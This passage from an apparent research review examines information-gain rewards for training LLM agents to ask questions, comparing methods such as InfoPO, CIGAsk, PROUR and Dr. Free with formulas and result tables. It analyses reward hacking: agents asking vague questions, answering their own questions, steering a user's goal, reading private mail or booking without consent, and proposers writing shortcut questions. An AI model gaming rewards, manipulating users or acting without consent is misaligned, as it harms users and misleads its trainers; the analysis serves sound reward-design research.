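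$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the earlier history and $\varnothing$ is the replacement text. The reward goes to the turn that prompted the feedback.

For example, an agent asks a traveller for a departure date, hears "14 May" and searches for flights on that day. If the geometric mean of the search command's token probabilities is 0.6 with the reply and 0.2 without it, the question earns $\ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.1$ nats. Any turn that receives feedback can earn the reward except the last, which has no next action. When Kong and colleagues changed the replacement text to another sentence, random tokens or a repeated blank token, the average score changed by less than 7%.

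InfoPO combines this with the task reward through a gate:

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \beta \, g \, A_{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s/T}}$$

The two advantages $A_{\text{task}}$ and $A_{\text{info}}$ come from separate comparisons within the group. The weight $\beta$ is fixed, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the task reward among the attempts. If all attempts earn the same task reward, $s$ is zero and $g$ is 0.5. If one of five attempts succeeds, $s$ is 0.4. On τ²-Bench, where $T$ is 0.05, $g$ then falls to 0.0003 and the information reward nearly disappears. On the other two benchmarks, $T$ is 0.5, so $g$ falls only to 0.31 and the information reward keeps much of its influence.

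Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, given the history. The proof compares the action's probability with its average over all the feedback the agent might have received. InfoPO uses a single replacement sentence instead of that average and divides by the number of tokens, so the theorem applies to an idealised version of the reward.

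A second theorem shows that an agent can't succeed reliably without a minimum amount of this information. If the assistant has to cancel the right one of four equally likely orders at least 90% of the time, the customer's replies must contribute at least 1.37 bits to its actions. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee success, since the replies can strongly affect the agent's actions and the agent can still cancel the wrong order.

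The tests covered eight environments in UserGym, which include travel planning and guessing games, as well as the programming benchmark ColBench and three domains of τ²-Bench. The average scores were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other reinforcement-learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
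| Full InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The averages combine 13 scores on different scales, and one environment with scores near 1.9 accounts for about a third of InfoPO's total. InfoPO still scored best among the methods for training Qwen2.5-7B on most of the benchmarks. On ColBench, it completed 42.6% of programming tasks, compared with 35.2% for the best rival. On τ²-Bench the differences were tiny, such as 18.1% against 17.5% in the telecom domain. Scoring each action twice made training take about 1.6 times as long on average.

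During training on UserGym, the information reward gradually became concentrated in the first few turns. The agent had learned to ask its most useful questions early and then act. In UserGym and ColBench, conversations grew longer at first, while individual messages became shorter. In τ²-Bench, where the untrained agent's conversations were already very repetitive, conversations and messages both became shorter from the start.

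### The designs compared

| Design | Target | Reward for a turn | Scorer | Turns that can earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO | Correct answer | Rise in its probability | Model in training | All but the last |
| A2TGPO | Correct answer | As IGPO, compared by turn position | Model in training | All but the last |
| CIGPO | Correct answer | Rise in its log-likelihood | Frozen reference model | Each reading turn before the last |
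| τ-Bench clarifier | User's goal | Rise in its log-likelihood per token | Clarifier in training | Questions to the user |
| InfoPO | Agent's next action | Log-likelihood with feedback minus without, per token | Model in training | All with feedback but the last |

A frozen scorer can also rate an agent's questions to a user, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which adds a separate bonus for asking only when necessary. *ECHO* (2026) bases each turn's credit on how the evidence changes the agent's belief about a set of candidates. In a game where the agent picks questions to narrow down the candidates, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters solved about as many cases as leading commercial models.

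Other designs also account for later results, since a question may become useful only after the next answer. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards a question for the information it obtains immediately, up to a cap, and adds an estimate of how well the conversations that follow it will end. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) combines the expected information gain of one question with a reward for the outcome after two more questions. Information gain can also guide training without being a reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which search attempts to continue when the training budget is limited.

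Some rewards called "information gain" don't measure any change in belief. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines an "information gain reward" as the overlap between the retrieved passages and the correct answer. For short answers, the reward depends only on whether the answer's text appears in the passages. A search can therefore earn the full reward even if the agent already knew the answer or the text appears in an unrelated context.

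### Influence is not the same as knowledge

InfoPO measures a change in the probability of the agent's own next action, which may not reflect what the agent has learned about the user's goal. Suppose the shop's assistant asks which order to cancel and the customer replies, "I'm in a hurry." The assistant apologises and promises to be quick. It probably wouldn't have written this without the reply, so the question earns a high reward even though the assistant knows no more about the order. Conversely, if the assistant already intends to cancel the shirt and the customer confirms it, the assistant becomes more certain, but the question earns almost nothing because the assistant does what it would have done anyway.

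The reward also depends on how well the agent uses the answers it receives. An agent with the weak belief updating that Zou and colleagues describe may ignore a valuable answer. If it does, its next action stays the same, and InfoPO gives the question no credit. A capable frozen scorer or teacher model could still recognise that the answer was useful, but only if the designer knows the goal to measure it against.

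Kong and colleagues used τ²-Bench to test whether InfoPO rewards sensible actions more than meaningless ones. Actions that they labelled good earned 0.380 on average, and meaningless ones earned 0.017. But "good" included any valid tool call that the agent hadn't misused or repeated, and any message that wasn't empty or repetitive. The test therefore shows that InfoPO gives little reward for useless repetition, but it doesn't show that the agent learned from the rewarded turns what the customer wanted.

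The experiments without a task reward suggest that the difference matters. IGPO's information reward, which is tied to the correct answer, worked slightly better on its own than the task reward alone. InfoPO's reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average only from 0.267 to 0.312, far below the 0.455 it reached with the task reward, and left Qwen3-4B slightly worse than before training. The two methods were tested on different tasks, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are consistent with the difference in targets, since an agent can increase the influence of feedback on its actions without getting any closer to what the user wants.

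## Which actions should be able to earn the reward, and why?

An agent that books travel can find out what a traveller wants by asking, by booking something and waiting for the reaction, or by reading the traveller's mail. Each of these can raise the probability that the scorer gives to the traveller's true goal, so each can earn an information-gain reward unless the designer limits which actions qualify. One reason for a limit is that some actions raise the reward without teaching the agent anything. Another is that some teach it a lot in ways the traveller would never have allowed.

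### The step that assumes a fixed goal

Deng and colleagues reward a clarifying question for raising the log-probability of the user's goal. To show that this rise measures the evidence in the answer, they use Bayes' rule. For a goal $G$, the conversation so far $x$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$, it gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid x,Q,A)}{P(G \mid x,Q)} = \frac{P(A \mid x,Q,G)}{P(A \mid x,Q)}$$

The left side divides by $P(G \mid x,Q)$, the goal's probability after the agent asks the question, but the reward starts from $P(G \mid x)$, its probability before the question. The derivation replaces the first with the second because users have settled on a goal before the agent asks about it.

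Without the replacement, an extra term remains. For any action $a$ and any observation $o$ that follows it,

$$\log\frac{P(G \mid x,a,o)}{P(G \mid x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(o \mid G,a,x)}{P(o \mid a,x)}}_{\text{evidence in the observation}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(G \mid x,a)}{P(G \mid x)}}_{\text{shift due to the action alone}}$$

The last term is zero when the agent asks a neutral question of someone whose goal is settled. Other actions can make the term positive, and the agent then earns a reward before it has observed anything.

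An action that changes the user's goal is the clearest example of one that should not earn the reward. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want any of four flights, and the agent remarks that sensible people take the 9 a.m. one. If this raises the probability that the traveller wants that flight to 0.7 and lowers each of the others to 0.1, the uncertainty drops from 2 bits to 1.36. The agent earns 0.64 bits on average for making the traveller more predictable, although it has learned nothing about what the traveller originally wanted. Benchmarks with simulated users usually fix the goal in writing, so this problem is more likely to appear with real people.

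An agent can also supply the answer itself. Suppose it writes "So you want the 9 a.m. flight" before the traveller has replied. This doesn't change the traveller's goal, and an ideal observer who knew the agent was guessing would not change its belief. But the scorer is a language model, and language models tend to give higher probability to text that is already in their input. If the scorer gives 0.7 to whichever flight the agent names, a correct guess earns 1.49 bits and a wrong one loses 1.32. Random guesses lose 0.62 bits on average. An agent that guesses correctly 70% of the time, perhaps because it has learned what travellers in the training data usually want, gains an average of 0.64 bits without asking anyone.

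CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, closes this gap with a different baseline. Deng and colleagues compare the conversation that includes the question and answer with one that includes neither. CIGAsk keeps the question in both versions and removes only the user's reply:

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x,Q,A) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid x,Q)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct final answer and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen scorer. Anything the agent wrote in its question now affects both terms. If the scorer's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, the difference between them equals the evidence in the reply, and the derivation no longer needs the replacement step.

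An action that alters the world breaks the derivation if it also changes the target. Booking a flight doesn't change which flight the traveller wanted, so the replacement is still valid when that is the target. But if the target is the flight the traveller will be on, the booking determines the answer, and the agent earns the full 2 bits for causing the fact it was supposed to discover.

### Four flights

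A reward that measures information correctly can still favour the wrong action. Suppose the traveller wants one of four equally likely flights, two in the morning and two in the evening, and that the goal is fixed and the scorer is perfect. A message in the traveller's mail names the flight. The agent can ask "Morning or evening?", book a flight without asking and hear whether it was right, or read the mail without permission.

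| Action | Average information gain | Did the traveller agree to it? | Can the agent undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Morning or evening?" | 1 bit | The traveller can decline to answer | Nothing to undo |
| Book one flight and hear yes or no | 0.81 bits | No | Perhaps, for a fee |
| Read the mail | 2 bits | No | No |

The first two figures are the same as in the shop example with four orders, because "Morning or evening?" works like the clothing question and the booking works like "Is it the shirt?". Even a wrong booking earns 0.42 bits, because it rules out one flight. Reading the mail leaves no uncertainty.

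The formula has no term for consent or for whether the agent can reverse the action, so the intrusion ranks first. Asking "Shall I book the 9 a.m. flight?" earns the same 0.81 bits as booking it without asking, because the traveller's yes or no carries the same information before the booking as after it.

The agent could also earn all 2 bits honestly by asking "Which flight do you want?" if the traveller gives a complete answer, but that only matches the reward for reading the mail. Reading the mail earns more if the designer subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, or if the agent has to ask two questions and the second counts for 10% less.

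Allowing only questions to earn the information reward removes that reward for making the booking and reading the mail, but doesn't forbid either action. Suppose the task reward is 1 for ending up with the right flight. An agent that reads the mail first earns 1, while one that asks a single question and then guesses earns 0.5 on average. The task reward alone then encourages the agent to read the mail, so the designer has to prevent the intrusion by other means, such as giving the agent no access to the mail.

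### Rewarding only clarifying turns

CIGAsk limits the scope with an indicator, a factor that is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent can think, ask for clarification or give its final answer. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = F\,\mathbf{1}[\text{final answer}] + \alpha\,\text{IG}_t\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{clarify}] + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{final answer}]$$

where $F$ is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the method keeps $\text{IG}_t$ between −0.5 and 2 nats, so one question can earn from −0.15 to 0.6. The bonus $b$ concerns when to ask. The agent gets 0.3 if it asks about a request that is labelled ambiguous and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear request, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

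The indicator excludes very little in this setting. Thinking and answering bring no reply from the user, so there is nothing to remove from the conversation and the information gain would be zero anyway. The indicator would matter more if the agent could also search or use tools, which the paper proposes as future work.

The main tests used PACIFIC, a set of questions about tables and text in financial reports. One question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked the user for "more context", learned nothing and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to give only the detail requested and never the answer.

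Before reinforcement learning, the model (Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on example conversations) scored 0.581 and never asked anything. The table gives the results for the full method and for each altered version. "F1" is the average answer score, and "F1 after asking" is the average over only the cases in which the agent asked at least once.

| Version | F1 | F1 after asking | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
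|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No timing bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No information term | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Scorer is the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| Timing bonus of 0.1 | 0.702 | – | 68.1% | 17.5% |
| Timing bonus of 0.5 | 0.703 | – | 78.9% | 18.8% |
| User played by Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 85.6% | 22.0% |
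| User played by Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46.2% | 13.0% |

With the information term alone, the agent asked questions about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% when it also had the timing bonus. This is partly because a reward for questions has no effect when none of the five attempts in a group contains one. CIGAsk also subtracts the average information reward of the questions in the group, so a question gains only if it beats that average, and a lone question gains nothing. The information term can therefore teach the agent which questions are better, but it doesn't directly encourage it to ask.

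Adding the information term to the task reward raised F1 by 0.053, adding the bonus raised it by 0.061, and adding both raised it by 0.112, so the two effects are roughly additive. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the information term mattered more. Without it, the agent asked about as often, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero.

Using the model being trained as the scorer worked worse than having no information term. F1 dropped to 0.607, and the average reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 between early and late training, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for the frozen scorer. The paper's explanation is that the reward for a question shifts whenever the model changes. Yet Deng and colleagues' clarifier and the search agents trained with IGPO both improved with a scorer that was still learning, so freezing the scorer isn't always necessary.

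All these results come from one training run per version. F1 was 0.736 without a bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus and a large one should both do worse than none, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the 0.05 that the information term added. The changes in how often the agent asked are much larger and easier to trust.

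The choice of simulated user mattered because a good question can earn a poor reward if the reply contradicts the user's intent. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the 7B simulator's reply matched the intent every time, but the 3B simulator's did so only once.

Even the full method asked many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If that share holds for the 1,952 test requests, the agent sought clarification on roughly 270 ambiguous requests and 430 clear ones, so about six in ten of these requests didn't need it. With a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, the same training produced a more selective agent, which sought clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

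The indicator also relies on the agent's own label for a turn. In some turns that the agent labeled as clarifications, it wrote a question and then a plausible answer without waiting for the user. In others, it only restated the request. Without the timing bonus, the share of clarifying turns that failed in these ways roughly doubled. These turns brought in little information and so should earn little, but they show that a label doesn't guarantee that the agent took the labeled action.

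### Rewarding only one part of the agent

A designer can avoid labels by splitting the agent and giving the information reward to a part that can only ask questions. FeudalGain, from *What does the user want?* (2021), does this in a dialogue system that helps people find restaurants or laptops. One policy asks about details such as the price range, by requesting them, confirming them or offering choices. Another policy handles everything else, including giving an address and saying goodbye, and decides when to call on the questioning policy. The questioning policy learns only from the information reward, and the other learns only from the task reward, which is 20 for success and −1 for each turn.

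The system keeps explicit probabilities for each detail, so it doesn't need a language model to do the scoring. The reward is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1. The questioning policy earns 1 if a question moves the probabilities for its own detail by at least 0.2, and −1 otherwise.

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a restaurant without mentioning a price. The system's questioning policy asks for a price range, and the user's reply changes the system's belief by 1.0, the maximum. The policy then checks whether the user means "cheap", and the user's yes changes the belief by 0.22. When the user asks for the address, the system's other policy says goodbye and the task fails. A task reward would have given the questioning policy −1 for each of its two questions, although both were sensible. The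 information reward gives it 1 for each.

*What does the user want?* warns against using this reward for actions that don't seek information. Users sometimes volunteer a detail, and the system would then reward the preceding action even though it was unrelated. The derivation is still correct, because the system did learn something, but the action didn't cause the learning and shouldn't get credit for it. If users volunteered the same detail after every action, comparing actions would cancel the error, but in practice the timing varies, so some actions are rewarded by luck.

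FeudalGain learned faster than a version whose questioning policy received the task reward. In a trial with human users, the researchers collected 400 conversations with each version after training it on only 200 simulated dialogues. Users judged 71% of FeudalGain's conversations successful, compared with 43% of the other version's, and FeudalGain's conversations averaged 6.5 turns, compared with 8.1. Users also rated whether the system asked for information when necessary, giving FeudalGain an average of 3.8 and the other version 3.0. These results are good evidence for using an information reward to train the questioning policy. They don't test the scope limit, because neither version gave the information reward to other actions.

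Dividing control between two policies may matter as much as the limit. The questioning policy can't prolong a conversation to collect more reward, because a separate policy decides whether to ask and loses a point every turn.

In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also trained a separate model to ask questions, in this case about writing tasks. Only the simulated user knew each task's procedure and required format. A question earned a reward of 1 if its answer drew on this hidden information and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o, whose weights stayed fixed, wrote the final texts. They met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% when the untrained version of the same questioner asked the questions.

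Deng and colleagues' clarifier can only ask or stay silent, and their main agent gets no information reward. Bookings and payments therefore can't earn the reward, but the main agent can still act too early. In one of their airline cases, a customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" without making clear whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The agent upgraded the cabin without the customer's explicit confirmation. Because the clarifier runs after tool calls, it asked about the budget only after the upgrade. The customer's answer was informative but came too late to prevent the mistake.

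### Matching the target to the source

Rewarding only questions to the user gives the agent no credit for finding facts elsewhere, which is a drawback when most of the missing facts are there. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* analysed 19,022 uncertain decisions by customer-service agents in τ-Bench. In 89.1% of them, the agent could have found what it needed in records, rules, calculations or the earlier conversation; the rest depended on something the user had to say. In 645 cases, the agent asked the user for information that its tools could have provided.

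The paper's system, PROUR, therefore rewards both questions and checks, but gives them different targets. A router decides which, if either, is needed by proposing five interpretations of the user's goal and considering possible next actions under each. If the interpretations lead to different actions, it sends a question to the user. If they agree but the next action is still uncertain, it sends a query to a verifier, which can look up records and check rules. If neither kind of uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the agent acts. For the traveller with four flights, the interpretations lead to four different bookings, so the router should choose a question.

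A single small model writes both kinds of query. Its reward is

$$R_t = \ell(Y_t \mid h_t,m_t,Q_t,A_t) - \ell(Y_t \mid h_t,m_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, $h_t$ is the history and $m_t$ is the router's choice. The target $Y_t$ is the user's goal for a question and the next action in a reference solution for a check. Ordinary actions earn no information reward. The verifier can use only tools that read, so a check can't change the correct next action by altering the records. This protects the assumption behind the derivation.

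On τ-Bench, the full system succeeded on 28.2% of tasks on average, against 17.4% for an agent without help. With the same router but an untrained query writer of the same size, success was 22.5%, so the training contributed about half of the gain. With one source switched off, success was 25.2% for questions alone and 22.9% for checks alone. Checks alone did about as well as the full system on airline tasks (30.0% against 29.3%) but slightly worse than no help on retail tasks (15.7% against 16.8%). These comparisons show the value of having both sources, but not what happens when the same queries are available and only some can earn the reward.

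When the router makes a mistake, it gives a query the wrong target. On 240 held-out airline decisions, its F1 score averaged 74% across the three choices, compared with 54% for a language model that chose directly. The router stays fixed during training, so the query writer can't learn to influence it to get easier targets.

A rule that allows only reading does not protect privacy either. In the flight example, reading the mail changes no records, so a verifier with access to the mail could earn the reward for this intrusion. The designer has to decide separately which records the verifier may open.

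### Rewarding every action that gets feedback

InfoPO takes the opposite approach and lets any action followed by feedback earn its reward, which measures how much the feedback changes the probability of the agent's next action. Kong and colleagues argue that nobody needs to mark the useful actions beforehand, because useless ones will earn little.

Their evidence is the τ²-Bench test mentioned earlier, in which good actions earned 0.380 on average (median 0.247) and meaningless ones 0.017 (median 0.012). The meaningless actions included invalid or repeated calls, repeated messages and ending the task too early. A separate label covered failed lookups from which the agent still learned something, such as that an order wasn't in the database.

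Kong and colleagues also grouped turns by the quality of the action that came next. The feedback had more influence on good next actions (0.275) than on meaningless ones (0.098), and the gap was widest for tool calls (0.553 against 0.110). This is reasonable evidence that the reward doesn't respond to just any change in the agent's behaviour. Part of the result follows from the labels, though, because a repeated call usually returns what the agent already knows, so its feedback has little to change.

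The test doesn't cover actions that are both informative and harmful. The stated definition of a good action doesn't require the user's permission or a way to undo the action. Booking a flight unasked and opening the traveller's mail are both valid calls that the agent hasn't made before. Unless the researchers counted such calls as misused, they would be labelled good, and a high reward for them would make the result look better. In the flight example, InfoPO would also give a higher reward for reading the mail than for asking "Morning or evening?". If the agent books immediately afterwards, reading the mail makes the right booking four times as likely, while the answer to the question makes it only twice as likely.

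A fairer test would compare the rewards for permitted and unpermitted actions that yield the same information. The formula gives no reason to expect those rewards to differ.

### How wide should the scope be?

The main reason to let many kinds of action earn the reward is that a narrower rule can leave out useful ones. An agent that can earn the reward only by asking has no incentive to look things up, which the τ-Bench analysis suggests is what it most often needs to do. InfoPO also improved agents in a box-pushing puzzle and an online shop, where there was no user to question. A designer who lists the permitted actions has to revise the list whenever the agent gets a new tool. If only some turns can earn the reward, an agent might also lose information on the other turns and then be rewarded for recovering it.

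The argument for a narrow scope is that rewarding a wrong action does more harm than failing to reward a useful one. An agent that gets no information reward for a useful search can still learn to make it from the task reward, only more slowly. But rewarding a booking the user didn't ask for trains the agent to make such bookings. A narrow scope also makes it easier to tell what the reward measures, because the designer has to check fewer ways an action could change the target or earn credit for luck.

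An action should be able to earn the reward if it leaves the target unchanged, the user has authorised it, and its consequences are not hard to reverse. These criteria are a better guide than the labels "question" and "tool call". Looking up an order that the customer has mentioned is a tool call and is usually harmless, while a leading question can change what the customer wants. A search of public flight times meets all three criteria. Reading private mail fails on consent, and a booking the user didn't ask for fails on consent and may also be hard to reverse.

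Requests for permission need separate treatment. Suppose a system is already 90% sure that the traveller wants the 9 a.m. flight, and the traveller confirms it. The belief moves by only 0.05 on FeudalGain's scale, so the confirmation earns −1, even though the traveller would want the system to check before making an expensive purchase. PROUR avoids this conflict by treating confirmations that company policy requires as ordinary actions and excluding them from the information reward.

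None of these studies trained two agents that differed only in whether the information reward applied to questions alone or to every action. CIGAsk's ablations remove the reward or change its scorer, FeudalGain replaces a task reward with an information reward, and PROUR's comparisons remove a source of information. Comparing InfoPO's scores with those of the narrower methods wouldn't isolate the effect of this choice either, because the methods also differ in target, base model and tasks. A direct test would hold these fixed, include tempting actions such as the unasked booking, and count how often each agent took them.

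## What do agents do when the wrong actions can collect the reward?

In published training runs, agents have exploited information rewards mostly by asking too many questions or overly broad ones. Models that write practice questions for search agents have exploited them by writing questions that can be answered without the intended evidence. An agent might also change what the user wants or take actions nobody requested. These exploits would be more serious, but the evidence for them so far comes from theory and small simulations.

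### Broad questions

InfoPO rewards a turn for how much the feedback changes the probability of the agent's next action. A long reply to "Could you tell me more?" may change that action a great deal without containing anything the task needs. Kong and colleagues checked whether their agents exploited this. They counted a question as targeted if it asked for at least one specific detail relevant to the task, such as an order number or an email address, and as generic if it was a broad opener. They then examined the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, both for the full method and for a version without the gate that limits the reward's influence:

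| Measure | Full InfoPO | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-paid turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-paid turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |
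| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more on average than targeted ones, and the agent talked for longer. When Kong and colleagues compared questions whose responses were similar in length, targeted questions earned 0.319 more than generic ones with the gate and 0.055 less without it. Removing the gate also lowered the success rate on τ²-Bench, from 18.1% to 15.0% in telecom, from 18.8% to 15.6% in retail and from 16.3% to 10.0% in airline.

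The gate shrinks the information reward when attempts at the same task earn different task rewards. Suppose one of five attempts succeeds, so each failed attempt has a task advantage of −0.5. One failed attempt contains a generic question whose information reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average. On UserGym, the information reward has a weight of 0.5 and the gate would be 0.31, so the question's total advantage is

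$$-0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.31 \times 1.5 = -0.27$$

and training makes the question less likely. With the gate fixed at 1, the total is $-0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.25$, and training encourages a question that didn't lead to success.

The gate gives no such protection when every attempt earns the same task reward, because the information reward alone then determines which turns training encourages. This is useful when every attempt has failed, but when every attempt has succeeded, it may encourage extra questions on a task the agent can already do.

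Some of the damage shown in the table could also come from giving the information reward more weight, not only from removing the gate. The gate never exceeds 0.5, so fixing it at 1 at least doubles that weight. In a separate test by Kong and colleagues, performance was stable for weights from 0.1 to 0.5 but dropped significantly at 2.0, which they attribute to the agent seeking feedback at the expense of the task. They plot this drop without stating its size. In the example above, a weight of 2.0 would give the generic question a total advantage of 0.43 even with the gate in place.

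### Simulated users who reveal too much

A broad question can also earn a high reward because the simulated user is too cooperative. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier with τ-Bench's standard simulated customer, a language model that is given the customer's goal in writing and reveals it gradually. The simulated customer answered questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by disclosing the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon learned to ask such vague questions repeatedly, which earned high information rewards but failed in more complex cases that needed precise questions. Deng and colleagues give no figures for this exploit.

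The information gain in this case was real. Each reply contained part of the customer's goal and so made the goal more probable, which even a perfect scorer would have rewarded. The fault was in the simulated customer, who could see the whole goal and which parts were still missing, while a real customer often doesn't know what the agent needs to hear.

Deng and colleagues therefore trained the clarifier with a stricter customer, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and reveals a detail only if the question is specific and relevant. If the clarifier copies the placeholder text from its instructions instead of writing a question, the customer replies "Who are you talking to?" In tests with the standard customer, the clarifier asked only 1.2 questions per task, so it had not learned to ask endlessly. But there are no test results for a clarifier trained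 with the standard customer, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Training with the stricter customer could also teach the clarifier that "Anything else?" is never worth asking, although real people sometimes mention something important in reply.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* combines a strict simulated user with two changes to the reward. The researchers removed goals or details from real requests to a commercial assistant, so they knew what was missing. Their simulated user reveals a missing item only if the agent's question matches it, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. The first change to the reward caps the immediate reward for each question, which keeps one very broad question from dominating training. The second gives a question that recovers nothing the average expected outcome of the other questions at that point, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.

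The trained model asked questions about 88% of requests with an unclear goal and 91% of requests that also lacked details, but only 5.2% of complete requests. Prompting the same base model to ask more made it question 42.8% of complete requests, up from 1.6%, but still fewer than half of the vague ones. Training can therefore teach a model to ask often without asking about every request. The main ablation in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* removes whole parts of the reward, so it doesn't show whether the cap, the penalty or the strict user did most to prevent unnecessary questions.

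### Questions that cost nothing

Even a specific question takes up the user's time, and an agent that isn't penalized for asking questions has little reason to stop. *Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty per question for an agent that corrects health misinformation. At each turn, the agent either asks the user a question or gives its final correction. A language model simulates users who differ in how well they understand health information and how firmly they hold the false belief.

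The reward for answering is the quality of the answer, which another language model scores for how well it suits the user. The reward for asking is

$$R_{\text{future}} - c\,n$$

where $R_{\text{future}}$ is the expected quality of the eventual answer, $n$ is the number of questions so far and $c$ is the cost per question. With a cost of 0.01, a third question has to improve the expected quality by more than 0.03. This is closer to the value of information than to information gain. The results for different costs were:

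| Cost per question | Turns | Answer quality (0 to 1) | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 | 6% |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 9% |

When there was no penalty for asking questions, the agent asked more and gave worse answers. Its quality score was 0.51, below the 0.57 for a method that never asked questions. Any penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 fixed the problem, so the designer doesn't have to set it precisely.

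The drop in quality is surprising because the reward for asking already depends on the final answer. If asking carried no penalty, an agent with accurate estimates would ask only when it expected a better answer. The training data may explain the drop. Song and colleagues scored an immediate answer by its own quality, but scored a question by the best result among the conversations that followed it. Suppose an immediate answer scores 0.70, and three conversations that begin with another question score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.72. Asking lowers the average score to 0.67, but scoring it by the best result makes it look 0.02 better than answering immediately. A small penalty for asking would cancel an error of that size.

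Agents can also ask too few questions. When Song and colleagues rewarded a question only for the improvement at the next turn, the agent stopped after 2.00 turns and its quality was 0.60. An agent therefore needs to look ahead, in addition to receiving a penalty for each question.

### Shortcuts to the answer

The probability of the correct answer can also rise for reasons unrelated to the evidence the designer wanted the agent to find.

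*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in systems that create their own training questions. One model, the proposer, writes questions, and another, the solver, learns to answer them by searching. Some questions are meant to require facts from several documents. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewarded the proposer according to how difficult the solver found its questions. When Qian and colleagues reproduced Dr. Zero with two small models, one wrote almost all of its supposed multi-document questions without searching, and the other wrote 85% of them that way. The passage the proposer started from already contained the answer in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively.

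The proposer learned this shortcut from a difficulty reward, but an ordinary information-gain reward can miss it too. If one passage is enough to answer a question, adding all the passages still makes the answer much more probable than having none. Dr. Free therefore subtracts the best shortcut:

$$g = \ell(A \mid q, \text{all passages}) - \max_{b \in B}\, \ell(A \mid q, b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that a scorer gives to the answer $A$ to question $q$. The set $B$ contains four kinds of shortcut: no passages, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage of the intended chain by itself. The proposer earns nothing for a negative $g$, and the reward levels off at 3 for large values.

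For example, suppose the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is 0.8 with all passages, 0.05 with none and 0.6 with the starting passage alone. The ordinary information gain is $\ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77$ nats. If the starting passage is the best shortcut, Dr. Free's gain is only $\ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29$ nats.

The difference can be even larger in practice. When Qian and colleagues left out the comparison with individual passages, one question about a chain of facts ending at the Macquarie River had a gain of 9.75 nats, which would have earned nearly the maximum reward. With the comparison, the gain was −0.12 nats, because one passage supported the answer slightly better than all of them together. The proposer also gets no information reward for writing the answer into the question, an exploit similar to the CIGAsk turns in which an agent answered its own question.

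To check whether the reward worked, Qian and colleagues used a language-model judge that couldn't see the correct answers. For each method, the table shows how many of 100 supposed multi-document questions had a shortcut:

| Shortcut | Dr. Zero | Difficulty reward with prepared chains | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Starting passage alone | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| One search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
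| Any single part of the chain | 88% | 51% | 5% |

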